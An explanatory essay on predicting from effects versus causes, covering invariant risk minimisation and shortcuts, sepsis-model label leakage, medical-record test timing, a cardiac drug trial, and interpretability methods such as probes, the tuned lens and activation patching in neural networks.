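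In one experiment, researchers inserted neutral words as shortcuts. For book reviews, they put "moon" or "sun" before common words such as "the" and "of". The inserted word matched the class 70% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but never in the final test. The researchers also added errors to 20% of the training labels, which made the shortcut more attractive than the real content.

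| Task | Ordinary, shortcut works | IRM, shortcut works | Ordinary, shortcut reversed | IRM, shortcut reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review helpfulness | 81.4% | 75.8% | 11.7% | 67.2% |
| News topic | 81.0% | 76.9% | 41.7% | 79.8% |
| Film genre | 81.2% | 79.0% | 14.7% | 72.8% |

They repeated this with two other kinds of shortcut. In one, a hidden common cause linked the shortcut to the class, and in the other, the link came from selecting which texts to include. Across the nine combinations of task and shortcut, IRM gained between 6.9 and 58.1 percentage points when the shortcut reversed, and lost between 2.2 and 11.7 points when it didn't.

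These figures also show how likely a reversal has to be for IRM to be worthwhile. On book reviews with inserted words, IRM loses 5.6 points if the shortcut keeps working and gains 55.5 if it reverses, so its expected accuracy is higher if the chance of a reversal is above about 9%. Across all nine combinations, this threshold ranges from about 4% to 36%.

Some of the gains are less certain. In a separate search over values of λ, ordinary training scored higher than IRM in every setting with a hidden common cause, which conflicts with the main results. Label errors also affected the comparison. On news topics with inserted words and no label errors, ordinary training reached 80.7% in this search, compared with 73.3% for IRM at its usual λ.

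Two further experiments used more realistic shortcuts. In the first, a model had to tell two professions apart from short biographies, in data where gender was a strong clue. When Grunenwald and colleagues reversed the relationship between gender and profession, IRM raised the average accuracy from 43% to 79% over ten pairs of professions. In the second, film reviews had actors' names inserted, with Morgan Freeman in positive reviews and Adam Sandler in negative ones. When the names were misleading, IRM with a large penalty was right 67% of the time, compared with 57% for ordinary training. On reviews without inserted names, IRM was less accurate than ordinary training, at 72% compared with 76%.

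*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021), an earlier study of medical data, found smaller benefits. Methods designed for new environments clearly beat ordinary training only when a spurious correlation was extreme in training and reversed in testing. Even then, they did much worse than a model trained without that correlation.

### Why a change in class frequency defeats IRM

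IRM can also reject a reliable effect. A positive result on the diagnostic test described earlier meant a 67% chance of disease in one population, but only 15% in another where the disease was rarer. If these two populations were the training environments, no single way of turning test results into risks would be best in both, so IRM would penalise using the test just as it would penalise a shortcut. Ignoring the test wouldn't satisfy IRM's constraint either, because the best constant guess is 10% in the first population and 1% in the second.

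The problem arises because IRM is designed to find a stable P(*Y* | *X*), while in an anticausal task the stable part is P(*X* | *Y*). Grunenwald and colleagues pointed this out and kept the film genres equally common in every environment, so their success on that task doesn't show that IRM can handle label shift.

The film-genre result shows that a predictor can be stable without using any causes of the target. Jiang and Veitch (2022), in *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts*, note that when all the inputs are effects, a rule to use only causes leaves a model with no inputs. For example, the kind of animal in a photo determines the shape in the image, so the shape is an effect. The background may also help identify the animal, because cows often stand on grass and camels on sand, but that relationship depends on where people take the photos.

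Jiang and Veitch therefore make a narrower assumption about what can change. They assume that an unobserved common cause, such as the location, affects both the target and other factors, such as the background, that influence the input. Only the distribution of this common cause can differ between environments. A predictor can then safely use effects of the target that those other factors don't influence, such as the animal's shape. If each class is also equally common in all environments, the best predictor that uses only these effects in one environment is also the best such predictor in the others.

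They don't discard the background entirely. Their model for environment *e* is

$$f^e(X) = g(X) + M^e h(X)$$

where *g* uses only the stable features, *h* represents the unstable ones, and $M^e$ is a set of weights specific to that environment. In a new environment without labelled examples, the model uses *g* by itself. Once a few labels are available, it can learn how the background relates to the animals there and add the correction.

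## What goes wrong when people act on a prediction made from effects?

Even a predictor that stays accurate in new conditions may not help someone decide what to do. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) compares a policymaker in a drought deciding whether to pay for a rain dance with a commuter who sees clouds and is deciding whether to take an umbrella. The policymaker should pay only if dancing causes rain, but the commuter only needs to know whether rain is likely enough to justify taking the umbrella.

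They write $X_0$ for the action, $Y$ for the outcome and π for the payoff, which can depend on both. A small change in the action changes the payoff by

$$\frac{d\pi}{dX_0} = \underbrace{\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial X_0}(Y)}_{\text{prediction}} + \underbrace{\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial Y}\,\frac{\partial Y}{\partial X_0}}_{\text{causation}}$$

The prediction term is the direct benefit of the action, which depends on the outcome. An umbrella, for example, is more useful when it rains. The causation term is the benefit from changing the outcome. It is zero for umbrellas, because they don't affect the weather. The prediction term is zero for rain dances, because a dance has no value unless it brings rain.

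A barometer can help a commuter decide whether to carry an umbrella, but it can't help anyone prevent a storm. In the earlier example, the chance of a storm was about 52% after a low reading, and it works out to about 12% after any other reading. If getting soaked is four times as bad as carrying an umbrella all day, the commuter should take one whenever the chance of a storm is above 25%, which means after every low reading and no other.

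The paper's main example is hip and knee replacement under Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people. The operation costs about $15,000 and recovery takes months, so it is futile for a patient who dies soon afterwards. Doctors already know that the surgery helps patients who live long enough, so they need to predict which patients will.

Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model on two thirds of the 98,090 patients in their data who had the operation in 2010, to predict death between one and twelve months after surgery. They left out deaths in the first month because the operation might have caused them. The model had 3,305 inputs from earlier insurance claims, including symptoms, injuries and visits to doctors, and nobody needed to know which of these shorten life.

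In that period, 4.2% of all the patients died, compared with 43.5% of those in the top 1% of predicted risk. (The paper's text gives 56%, but 43.5% fits better with its statement that this group accounted for a tenth of the futile operations.) Across Medicare, giving the operations of the riskiest 10% of patients to eligible patients with a typical risk would have avoided 10,512 futile operations and redirected $158 million a year. It would also have postponed surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived.

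Even this decision involves a causal assumption. The patients closest to death might also have had the most pain, and so the most to gain from surgery. The researchers checked this by looking at visits for joint pain, physiotherapy and injections, and found that none varied significantly with predicted risk.

### Explaining and predicting

Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, distinguishes explanatory modelling, which tests an existing causal theory, from predictive modelling, which estimates the target for new cases. An explanatory model takes its form from the theory, and its coefficients are supposed to represent causal effects, whereas a predictive model needs only associations and can take its form from the data.

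The two kinds of modelling treat errors differently as well. The expected squared error of a prediction $\hat f(x)$ for a new case has three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-\hat f(x))^2\big] = \mathrm{Var}(Y) + \mathrm{Bias}^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\hat f(x))$$

Prediction error has three parts: Var(*Y*), which is noise that no model can remove; bias, which comes from using the wrong model; and estimation variance, which comes from fitting the model to a limited sample. Someone who wants to predict the target should accept some bias if that lowers the total error, even though someone who wants to explain it would try to remove that bias.

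Leaving out a real cause can improve a prediction when the cause's coefficient is estimated imprecisely. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a regression that estimates one coefficient as 1 ± 0.001 and another as 4 ± 10. Suppose the second variable is a cause with a true coefficient of 4, the standard error of its estimate is 10, and the two variables are uncorrelated. When that variable equals 1, keeping it adds 10² = 100 to the expected squared error, while dropping it adds 4² = 16.

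Shmueli recommends choosing predictors by the strength of their association with the target, the quality of the data, and whether their values will be available when someone needs the prediction. For example, the barrel a wine ages in helps explain its quality, but it can't help forecast that quality while the grapes are still on the vine. Missing data can also be a good predictor. For instance, gaps in a company's financial statements may help predict fraud.

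### When the timing of a test predicts better than its result

In medical records, doctors' choices of what to measure and when are also informative. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 669,452 patients who visited two Boston hospitals between July 2005 and June 2006. They tried to predict which patients would be alive three years after that period ended.

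For each type of laboratory test, one study compared models that used the result with models that used the timing: the hour, the day of the week and how long ago the patient had last taken the same test, if ever. All the models also included age, sex and race.

White blood cell counts show why timing matters. A count that is too low or too high can be a sign of serious illness. But among patients tested at 4 am whose count was normal, 85.4% survived, compared with 93.0% of those with a low count at 4 pm and 91.4% of those with a high count at 4 pm. Doctors rarely order this test in the middle of the night unless they are worried about the patient. The hour is therefore a proxy for how ill the patient looked:

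```
illness  →  doctor's concern  →  test at 4 am
illness  →  death
```

The same pattern appeared across many tests. For 174 tests, the timing or the result improved on age, sex and race as a predictor of survival, and for 118 of those the timing predicted survival better than the result did. Having a test at all was associated with survival for 233 of 272 tests. For most of these, patients who had the test were less likely to survive, but for 22 they were more likely to. The 22 included cholesterol tests, which doctors often order at routine check-ups.

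Agniel and colleagues deliberately kept their models simple and looked at one type of test at a time, so timing might add less to a model that also included the patient's diagnoses and drugs. Some test results also vary naturally over the day, which could account for part of the association with the hour.

Doctors still can't use the timing of a test to guide treatment. As they point out, no clinician would delay a test to improve a patient's chance of survival. The prediction is also of little use to the doctor who ordered the test at 4 am, because much of the evidence for it is that doctor's own concern. It could be more useful to an insurer estimating life expectancy.

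It can be hard to stop a model from using information such as which tests doctors ordered. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, a study of patients at a university hospital, filled in missing test results before making predictions, but notes that the model still had partial access to the pattern of orders.

### A sepsis model that followed the doctors

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, a US medical records software company, released a model to warn hospitals about patients likely to develop it. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. It scored each patient from 0 to 100 at regular intervals, and one of its inputs was whether the patient had received antibiotics.

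*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested this version on 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between 2018 and 2020. Patients developed sepsis in 4.9% of them. The researchers took the highest score in each stay up to a cut-off time, which they varied. The strictest cut-off included only scores from before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood during sepsis.

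| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until clinicians acted, if they did so earlier | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. At the strictest cut-off, 5% of flagged patients developed sepsis, about the same share as among all patients. In 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered at least one of these tests or treatments before the patient met the formal criteria.

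Kamran and colleagues call the problem label leakage. The inputs contained signs that clinicians had already recognised the illness, so the model could score well in a standard evaluation without giving them any new information.

Leakage probably doesn't account for the whole drop, because earlier predictions are harder for any model. The researchers also built a simple model from vital signs, nurses' assessments, demographics and past visits, with no information about clinicians' orders. When they moved the cut-off to before clinicians acted, its AUC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, compared with a fall of 0.15 for the Epic model.

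Other hospitals also got little warning. In two county emergency departments in 2023, the median alert came 0 minutes before sepsis began, according to *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*.

### Did the newer version still depend on doctors' suspicions?

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can train on its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and fell to between 0.80 and 0.90 when only scores from before clinicians acted were counted. For correctly flagged patients, the median warning came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before clinicians acted, depending on the health system.

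These figures leave out sepsis cases that clinicians never treated, because the definition required a culture and antibiotics. The hospitals were also using the alerts at the time, so an alert could prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, which would help the patient meet the definition and make the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis was about as common as before the new version, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

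A second study avoided the problem by hiding the scores from clinicians. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the new version on 198,494 encounters in the Mass General Brigham system. The model's AUC was 0.89 under the sepsis definition they had trained it on. The AUC didn't fall when they counted only scores from before the first culture or the first intravenous antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate test. But a measure of the precision of its alerts rose from 0.24 to 0.38 under that same lactate restriction, so it is unclear how much the model relied on doctors' suspicions.

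The new version still produced many false alarms. When Wong and colleagues set the threshold to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis. Evaluating a model on the highest score from each stay can also make it look better than it seems to ward staff, who see one score after another. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) found an AUC of 0.86 for the highest scores and 0.62 for individual scores.

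A warning that comes before the official onset of sepsis can still be too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read about real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7 hours before the onset time given by a definition that many models use for training. A warning three hours before that onset would have come four hours too late for them, on average.

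### The drain in the X-ray

Images can also contain traces of treatment, such as the chest tubes in the X-rays of collapsed lungs mentioned earlier. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) found that in the CXR14 dataset, most X-rays labelled as showing a collapsed lung also showed a chest tube. A classifier did far worse on the cases without chest tubes than it did overall.

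An overall score can hide this. Suppose 80 of 100 patients with a collapsed lung have a drain, and a classifier detects 76 of these but only 10 of the other 20. It detects 86% of all cases, but only half of those without a drain, which are the ones doctors might have missed.

Graf, Sitek and colleagues (2020), in *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays*, built a classifier that locates the lungs and then examines the patches most likely to show a collapse. It performed about equally well whether or not the patient had a chest drain, and it identified cases that doctors had missed. The classifier still predicts from an effect, because the collapse changes how the lung looks on the X-ray, but that change is visible before anyone makes a diagnosis.

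### Treating a predictor of death

People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s, doctors could suppress these beats with drugs, but *Preliminary report* (1989) notes that nobody knew whether the drugs lowered the risk of death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested the hypothesis that suppressing the beats would prevent deaths from arrhythmia, an abnormal heart rhythm (Pratt and Moye, *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*).

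The trial recruited heart-attack survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour and few or no symptoms from them. Only patients whose extra beats could be suppressed with one of the drugs entered the main comparison, where the researchers randomly assigned them to that drug or a placebo. The drugs were therefore already known to reduce the predictor, extra beats, in these patients.

The researchers stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. The Heart Rhythm Society's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 1989* lists the deaths over an average of 10 months:

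| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Anything else | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

After one year, 90% of the patients on the drugs were alive, compared with 95% of those on the placebo, according to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010). A follow-up trial of a third drug, moricizine, also ended early. According to the same report, it was stopped because too many patients died of heart problems in their first two weeks on the drug and there was little chance of showing a long-term benefit.

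Deaths more than doubled, whereas suppressing the extra beats would have made no difference if they were only a proxy for heart damage. The drugs therefore almost certainly did more than suppress the beats, and affected survival by some other route that the researchers couldn't identify. This is why the trial can't show whether the beats themselves ever cause death. Suppressing them may have saved some patients while the drugs' other effects killed more.

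A doctor deciding whether to prescribe the drugs needed to know their total effect on survival, and the number of extra beats was a bad guide to it. A model that predicted death from that number would have forecast fewer deaths in the group taking the drugs.

### When are effects the right inputs?

A doctor can still use symptoms, which are effects of a disease, to work out which disease a patient has, and then rely on randomised trials to decide which treatment helps people with that disease. The prediction in the payoff formula then comes from the symptoms, and the causal effect from the trials.

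Predictions of this kind can be very valuable. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2024) estimated the social return on algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education, and found that each brought large benefits and was a "free lunch". Ludwig and his coauthors see this as a case for more development and careful evaluation, not necessarily for using the algorithms everywhere.

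An effect is useful for prediction only if it can be measured in time, and sometimes it can be measured sooner than the cause. Agniel and colleagues note that a blood culture may take several days to confirm a bacterial infection. Doctors can much more quickly detect a high white blood cell count, which is an effect of the infection.

A prediction meant to inform a decision also shouldn't rely on an effect of that decision. A drain on an X-ray can't help a doctor decide whether to insert one, but a hospital could use it to count past cases of collapsed lung. Similarly, researchers whose insurance data don't include test results could use short gaps between tests to guess which results were abnormal.

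The link between warning signs and outcomes can change once people start using a model. If a sepsis alert leads to early treatment that prevents sepsis, the records will show a high score and no sepsis. A new model trained on those records could learn that the same warning signs are harmless, unless it takes the treatment into account.

Predictions from effects also become unreliable when someone changes the effect without changing its cause. Suppose inspectors use online complaints to decide which restaurants to visit. A restaurant with a dirty kitchen could avoid inspections by getting the complaints removed instead of cleaning. The inspectors could detect this by also visiting some restaurants at random and checking whether those with few complaints were still cleaner than the rest.

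## Why do a network's later activations predict its output so well?

Researchers can record every activation in a neural network and change any of them, so they can measure how well an activation predicts the output separately from how much it influences the output.

A toy network shows how far apart these two measurements can be. Four independent components, each with mean 0 and variance 1, add up to a late activation *L*, which sets the output *O*. The network also makes a slightly noisy copy of *L*, called *S*, which no other part of the network uses:

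$$L = c_1 + c_2 + c_3 + c_4, \qquad O = L, \qquad S = L + \varepsilon$$

*L* has variance 4, and the noise ε has variance 0.1. Removing an activation here means replacing it with its average, which is zero.

| Activation | Share of the output's variance explained | Result of removing it |
|---|---|---|
| One component | 25% | The output loses a quarter of its variance |
| *L* | 100% | The output is always zero |
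| *S* | 98% | The output stays the same |

*S* predicts the output almost four times as well as any component does, although it has no influence on the output. As with the symptoms of a disease, this is because *S* reflects all four components, while each component carries information only about itself. By the break-even formula, the noise in *S* could grow from 0.1 to 12 before a single component predicted the output equally well.

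A regression doesn't show the difference either. Regressing the output on *S* and one component gives *S* a weight of 0.97 and the component a weight of 0.03. But raising the component by one unit raises the output by one unit, while raising *S* doesn't change the output.

*L* predicts the output perfectly and also controls it completely. A late activation can therefore predict the output accurately whether it has full influence on the output or none.

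### Late activations as causes, copies and effects

People often call late activations "downstream", but *L* is downstream of the components and upstream of the output. It is the output's nearest cause, so predicting the output from *L* is causal prediction. *L* predicts the output well because the mechanism between them is almost deterministic, like the one between a gas grill's controls and its flame. If the target is instead something the network computed earlier, such as the value of *c*₁, then *L* is an effect of the target, and predicting from *L* is anticausal.

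*S* is an effect of *L*, not of the output, so forcing the output to a different value wouldn't change *S*. *S* and the output share a cause, like a barometer's reading and a storm.

By design, some of a transformer's activations can't affect its output. A language model computes final-layer activations at every position in the text but predicts the next token only from those at the last position. The final-layer activations at earlier positions may contain information about that token, but they can't affect the prediction. Even at the last position, some directions in the residual stream may have no effect on the final step.

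Activations can also be effects of the output. A language model writes one token at a time and takes each new token as input for the next step, so the activations at positions after an answer depend on the answer. Changing these activations can alter the rest of the text, but not the answer.

These activations can predict the answer better than all of its causes inside the network. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 70% and "Lyon" 30%, and a random draw picks the word. For this prompt, no probe of the activations before the draw can predict the word with more than 70% accuracy. At the next position, the chosen word is part of the input, so a probe of the activations there can identify it every time. The random draw corresponds to the noise *N*₁ in the chain *C → Y → E*, which is present in the effect but not in the cause.

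| Activation | Relation to the output | Does changing it change the output? | Is predicting the output from it anticausal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the path to the output | Cause | Yes | No |
| Unused copy | Shares a cause with it | No | Only loosely, as it is an effect of the earlier decision |
| At a position after the answer | Effect | No | Yes |

A researcher who wants to forecast a model's answer should exclude positions after the answer from the probe's training data. Otherwise the probe can rely on effects of the answer, like a classifier that recognises a collapsed lung by the chest tube used to treat it.

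### More readable, but not more informative

Apart from the final random draw, a standard network is deterministic, and each layer depends only on the one before it. The complete state at any layer therefore fixes the output or, for a language model, the probability of every possible next token. A later layer as a whole contains no more information about the output than an earlier one, so extra information can't explain why late activations predict it so well.

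Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, put this in terms of the data processing inequality. If *Z* depends on *X* only through *Y*, then

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$$

where *I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. An image classifier's later layers therefore can't contain more information about what is in the image than its earlier layers do.

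The early layers of language models don't seem to lose information either. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) that two different prompts almost surely produce different final activations at the last position of a standard text-generating transformer. The result assumes random starting parameters and holds after any finite number of ordinary training steps. The complete state at each layer determines those final activations, so it must also identify the prompt.

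They tested this on six models with billions of comparisons and never found two prompts with the same activations. They also wrote an algorithm that recovers the text from one layer's activations at all positions. It tries tokens at the first position until one reproduces the recorded activation, then repeats this for each later position. The proof doesn't cover every network in use. For example, rounding parameters to fewer digits can give two prompts the same activations.

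The output usually becomes easier for a simple probe to read from one layer to the next. Suppose the staircase light from earlier is on when its two switches are in different positions. If *a* and *b* are 0 or 1 depending on the positions, a linear regression on *a* and *b* explains none of the variation in the light. If a later layer computes (*a* − *b*)², a regression on that number explains all of it. The layer has only put the information already in *a* and *b* into a form that a linear probe can use.

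Alain and Bengio measured this in ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. They trained a separate linear probe at each stage to predict the correct class. The probe's error was 99% at the input, 94% after the first block of layers and 31% after the last.

Part of this improvement came from giving the later probes more features. To keep the probes small, Alain and Bengio averaged each channel over the whole image, which left three numbers at the input, one for each colour, and 2,048 at the end. But the error also fell among blocks with the same number of channels, from 77% to 51% over the six blocks with 1,024 channels and from 41% to 31% over the last three.

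Probes can become more accurate at later layers even when the layers have learned nothing. In a small digit-recognition network, the probes' error fell from 8% to 2% before the network had been trained, because random layers combine the pixels in new ways.

Late layers are good places to read information needed for a network's output, but information that is no longer needed can be harder to read there than in earlier layers. In *From Edges to Depth*, Sanghavi (2026) probed a vision transformer trained only to classify images. Probes located the boundaries of objects best after layer 5, with an average precision of 0.83 (1 would be perfect). After the last of the 12 layers, this fell to 0.62, barely above the 0.59 for an untrained network. Probes estimated the distance to each part of a scene best around layer 8, with an average error of 0.88 metres, which grew to 0.99 metres by the last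 layer.

Probes also usually read only one position, component or direction, which can contain much less information than the whole layer. In the toy network, the four components together predict the output perfectly, but a probe that reads only one of them explains 25%. In a language model, the activation at the last position initially contains information about only the last token and its place in the text. It predicts the output better in later layers partly because attention has brought in information from other positions. So information about the output can increase with depth in a single position or component.

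### Reading the output from intermediate layers

A transformer's residual stream gives another reason why late activations predict the output. Each layer adds an update to the running total, and the final step converts the total into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write the scores as a function of the activation $\mathbf{h}_\ell$ at any layer ℓ, which amounts to

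$$\text{logits} = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}\Big[\mathbf{h}_\ell + \sum_{k \ge \ell} F_k(\mathbf{h}_k)\Big]$$

Here $F_k$ is the update from layer *k*, Norm rescales the total, and the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the result into scores. Fewer updates remain after later layers. If four successive layers each added one component of the toy network, the running total would explain 25%, 50%, 75% and then 100% of the output's variance.

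The logit lens (2020) leaves out the sum and applies the final step directly to an intermediate activation. This lists the tokens the model would predict if it skipped its remaining layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of a 12-layer model that is given A B C A B. The correct continuation, C, might enter the top 20 candidates at layer 6 and reach first place only at the last layer.

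The logit lens assumes that intermediate layers use the same format as the final one, which isn't always true. Belrose and colleagues found that in two models, BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top candidate was often just the input token in more than half of the layers. Their alternative, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each layer:

$$\text{TunedLens}(\mathbf{h}_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell \mathbf{h}_\ell + \mathbf{b}_\ell)$$

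The tuned lens uses a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $\mathbf{b}_\ell$, fitted to bring its prediction at layer $\ell$ as close as possible to the model's final prediction. It predicted text better than the logit lens in every model tested, and its predictions tended to improve from one layer to the next.

A probe trained this way will use anything that predicts the output, including copies such as *S*. Belrose and colleagues therefore looked for the directions that most affected the tuned lens and removed them from the model's activations. Removing them also tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's output. This is evidence that the lens mostly relies on what the model uses, but some of the tokens it displays may still have no effect on the output. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out, the decoded tokens show at most what someone can recover from the activation.

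Predictions read from a model's early layers often differ from its final output. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) applied the tuned lens to four language models. In Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top candidates after the first layer were among the ten most common tokens, such as "the", compared with about 33% of the final predictions. The later layers replaced almost 80% of these early candidates. With little context, a common word is the best guess, so an early reading may reflect word frequencies more than the prompt.

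Middle layers can also contain information other than a guess at the next token. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a small change at one layer would affect the final layer, averaged over many positions and a thousand prompts. The researchers applied it to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 while the model followed an instruction to count to five and introspect. The lens produced words such as "halfway" and "thoughts" in the middle layers, and switched to the next token only in the last few layers. Middle-layer activations may therefore predict the next token poorly because much of what they contain serves other purposes.

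### A vision transformer that counts

In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) measured decodability and influence in the same 12-layer vision transformer. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and keeps a vector, called a token, for each one. An extra token, called CLS, collects information about the whole image. In a standard vision transformer, the final classifier takes only CLS as input.

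Huang and Chang trained the network to count black squares and rectangles on an empty background. Each image had between 1 and 10 objects, and each patch was either completely black or completely empty. They made 100 images for each count and trained on three quarters of them until the network got every image right.

Linear probes, trained to read the count from a single token (on an object, on the background, or CLS), measured decodability. Activation patching measured influence by moving tokens between the model's runs on two images, one layer at a time, to see whether the answer changed. In the simplest pair, one image contained objects A and B and the other only A, so the correct answers were 2 and 1.

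| Layers | Tokens on objects | CLS token |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Hard to decode. Adding or removing B's token changes the count. | Hard to decode and no influence |
| Middle | Still weakly decodable. Swapping A's token changes the count. | Over 90% decodable, but no influence |
| Final | Over 90% decodable, but no influence | Decodable and influential |

In the middle layers, putting A's token from the two-object image into the one-object run changed the answer from 1 to 2, and the reverse swap changed it from 2 to 1. This is surprising because A was in both images, so swapping its token shouldn't matter if the token only represents A. By the middle layers, A's token must contain something about the other objects.

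An object's token contains incomplete information about the count. In another test, one image had a rectangle and two squares, and the other had only the rectangle. Moving the rectangle's token from the first run to the second raised the answer from 1 to 2 at layers 7 and 8 (counting from 0), but never to 3. This fits the probes' low accuracy. The token resembles a single component in the toy network, which pushes the output in the right direction but predicts it poorly.

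The final-layer object tokens resemble *S* in that they contain the count but no longer affect the answer. They can't affect it at the last layer, because the classifier uses only CLS, but their loss of influence began earlier. In a test with four objects, moving the rectangle's token raised the answer at layers 6 to 8 and had no effect from layer 9 on, even though the token could still have affected CLS at layers 9 and 10.

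CLS in the middle layers needs a different explanation, because it lies on the path to the output. Huang and Chang suggest that later layers keep writing new information from the object tokens into CLS, which would overwrite the patch. They call this explanation preliminary. If it is right, patching an activation can fail to change the output even when the activation is on the path to it.

The study covers one network and one artificial task, with 20 pairs of images for the patching. Its two measures also set different standards, because the probe had to identify the exact count out of ten, while a patch only had to change the answer from, say, 1 to 2. An activation that encoded only whether there was more than one object could pass the patching test and still do badly with the probe.

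Two studies of language models found similar gaps. In one, *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026), the arrangement of a model's activations matched the sizes of the quantities they represented most closely at layer 23. But changing the activations at that layer along the direction for size had only 1.2 times the effect of changing them in a random direction. At layer 5, where the match was weaker, it had 4.1 times the effect. The researchers derived the direction from only 26 data points in a space of 4,096 dimensions, which means that many other directions would have fitted the data equally well.

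*Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026) studied inputs that models got wrong after a small alteration. In the 14-billion-parameter version of the language model Qwen2.5, inserting activations from the unaltered input (patching) corrected 73% of the failures when done in the first third of the layers and 42% in the last third. Yet the signal that the model was about to fail became clear only in late layers. Random patches also corrected about 20% of the failures, so the effect of using the unaltered input's activations is smaller than these percentages.

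### Components that act through other components

An earlier study, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), traced such a path in detail in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, as it completed sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. For example, if a sentence begins with Mary and John going to a shop and breaks off after "John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". The model gave the correct name a higher probability than the repeated one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences.

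Wang and colleagues studied the model's attention heads, the parts of an attention block that each move information from some positions to others. They found 26 heads that do most of the work:

1. Some heads act at the second "John" and detect that this name has appeared before.
2. S-Inhibition Heads (S for the subject, John) bring that information to the end of the sentence, where the model has to predict the next word.
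3. Name Mover Heads look back at the names and copy one of them to the output. The S-Inhibition Heads steer their attention away from John, so they mostly copy "Mary".

Ordinary activation patching shows only that a head matters, not how. Wang and colleagues developed path patching, which changes a head's output only along chosen routes, replacing it with the head's output on a sentence with three unrelated names. When they patched the direct route from each head to the logits, only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect, including three Name Movers. (Removing all three still barely changes the answer, because backup heads take over.) When they patched the route to the Name Movers instead, they found four important S-Inhibition Heads in earlier layers, which work mainly by changing what the Name Movers attend to.

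The S-Inhibition Heads pass on which name to avoid and, more importantly, where in the sentence it first appeared, so a search for "Mary" in their output would miss what they do. The position alone doesn't help predict the answer, because if John is the second person in the sentence, the answer could be Mary, Anna or anyone else who comes first. But giving the model the wrong position makes it attend to the wrong name. The position is like one switch on the staircase, which affects the light without predicting it. The Name Movers are easier to recognise because they write the answer itself, in the form the final step reads.

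In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences of nested brackets such as ([{}]), in which each closing bracket has to match the most recent bracket still open. They knew exactly what the model had to keep track of in this task. They could decode how deeply the brackets were nested, how far apart brackets were in the nesting structure, and which opening bracket needed closing next.

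Of these, only the second layer's attention to the right opening bracket mattered much under intervention. On harder versions of the task, blocking that attention lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. Removing the residual stream's directions for nesting depth and distance had almost no effect.

Those directions may still have had an effect earlier, since other interventions showed that they help determine where the second layer attends. The probes could therefore have found something left over from a step the network had already completed. The close match for the opening bracket is also less surprising because Sharma and colleagues read it from the same attention weights they later blocked.

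### When decodability and influence coincide

Sometimes the best place to read a property is also where it has the most influence. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, studied Chameleon-7B, a 32-layer model trained on text and images. They computed the direction that separates the average text token from the average image token and removed it from the model's activations while the model answered text-only questions.

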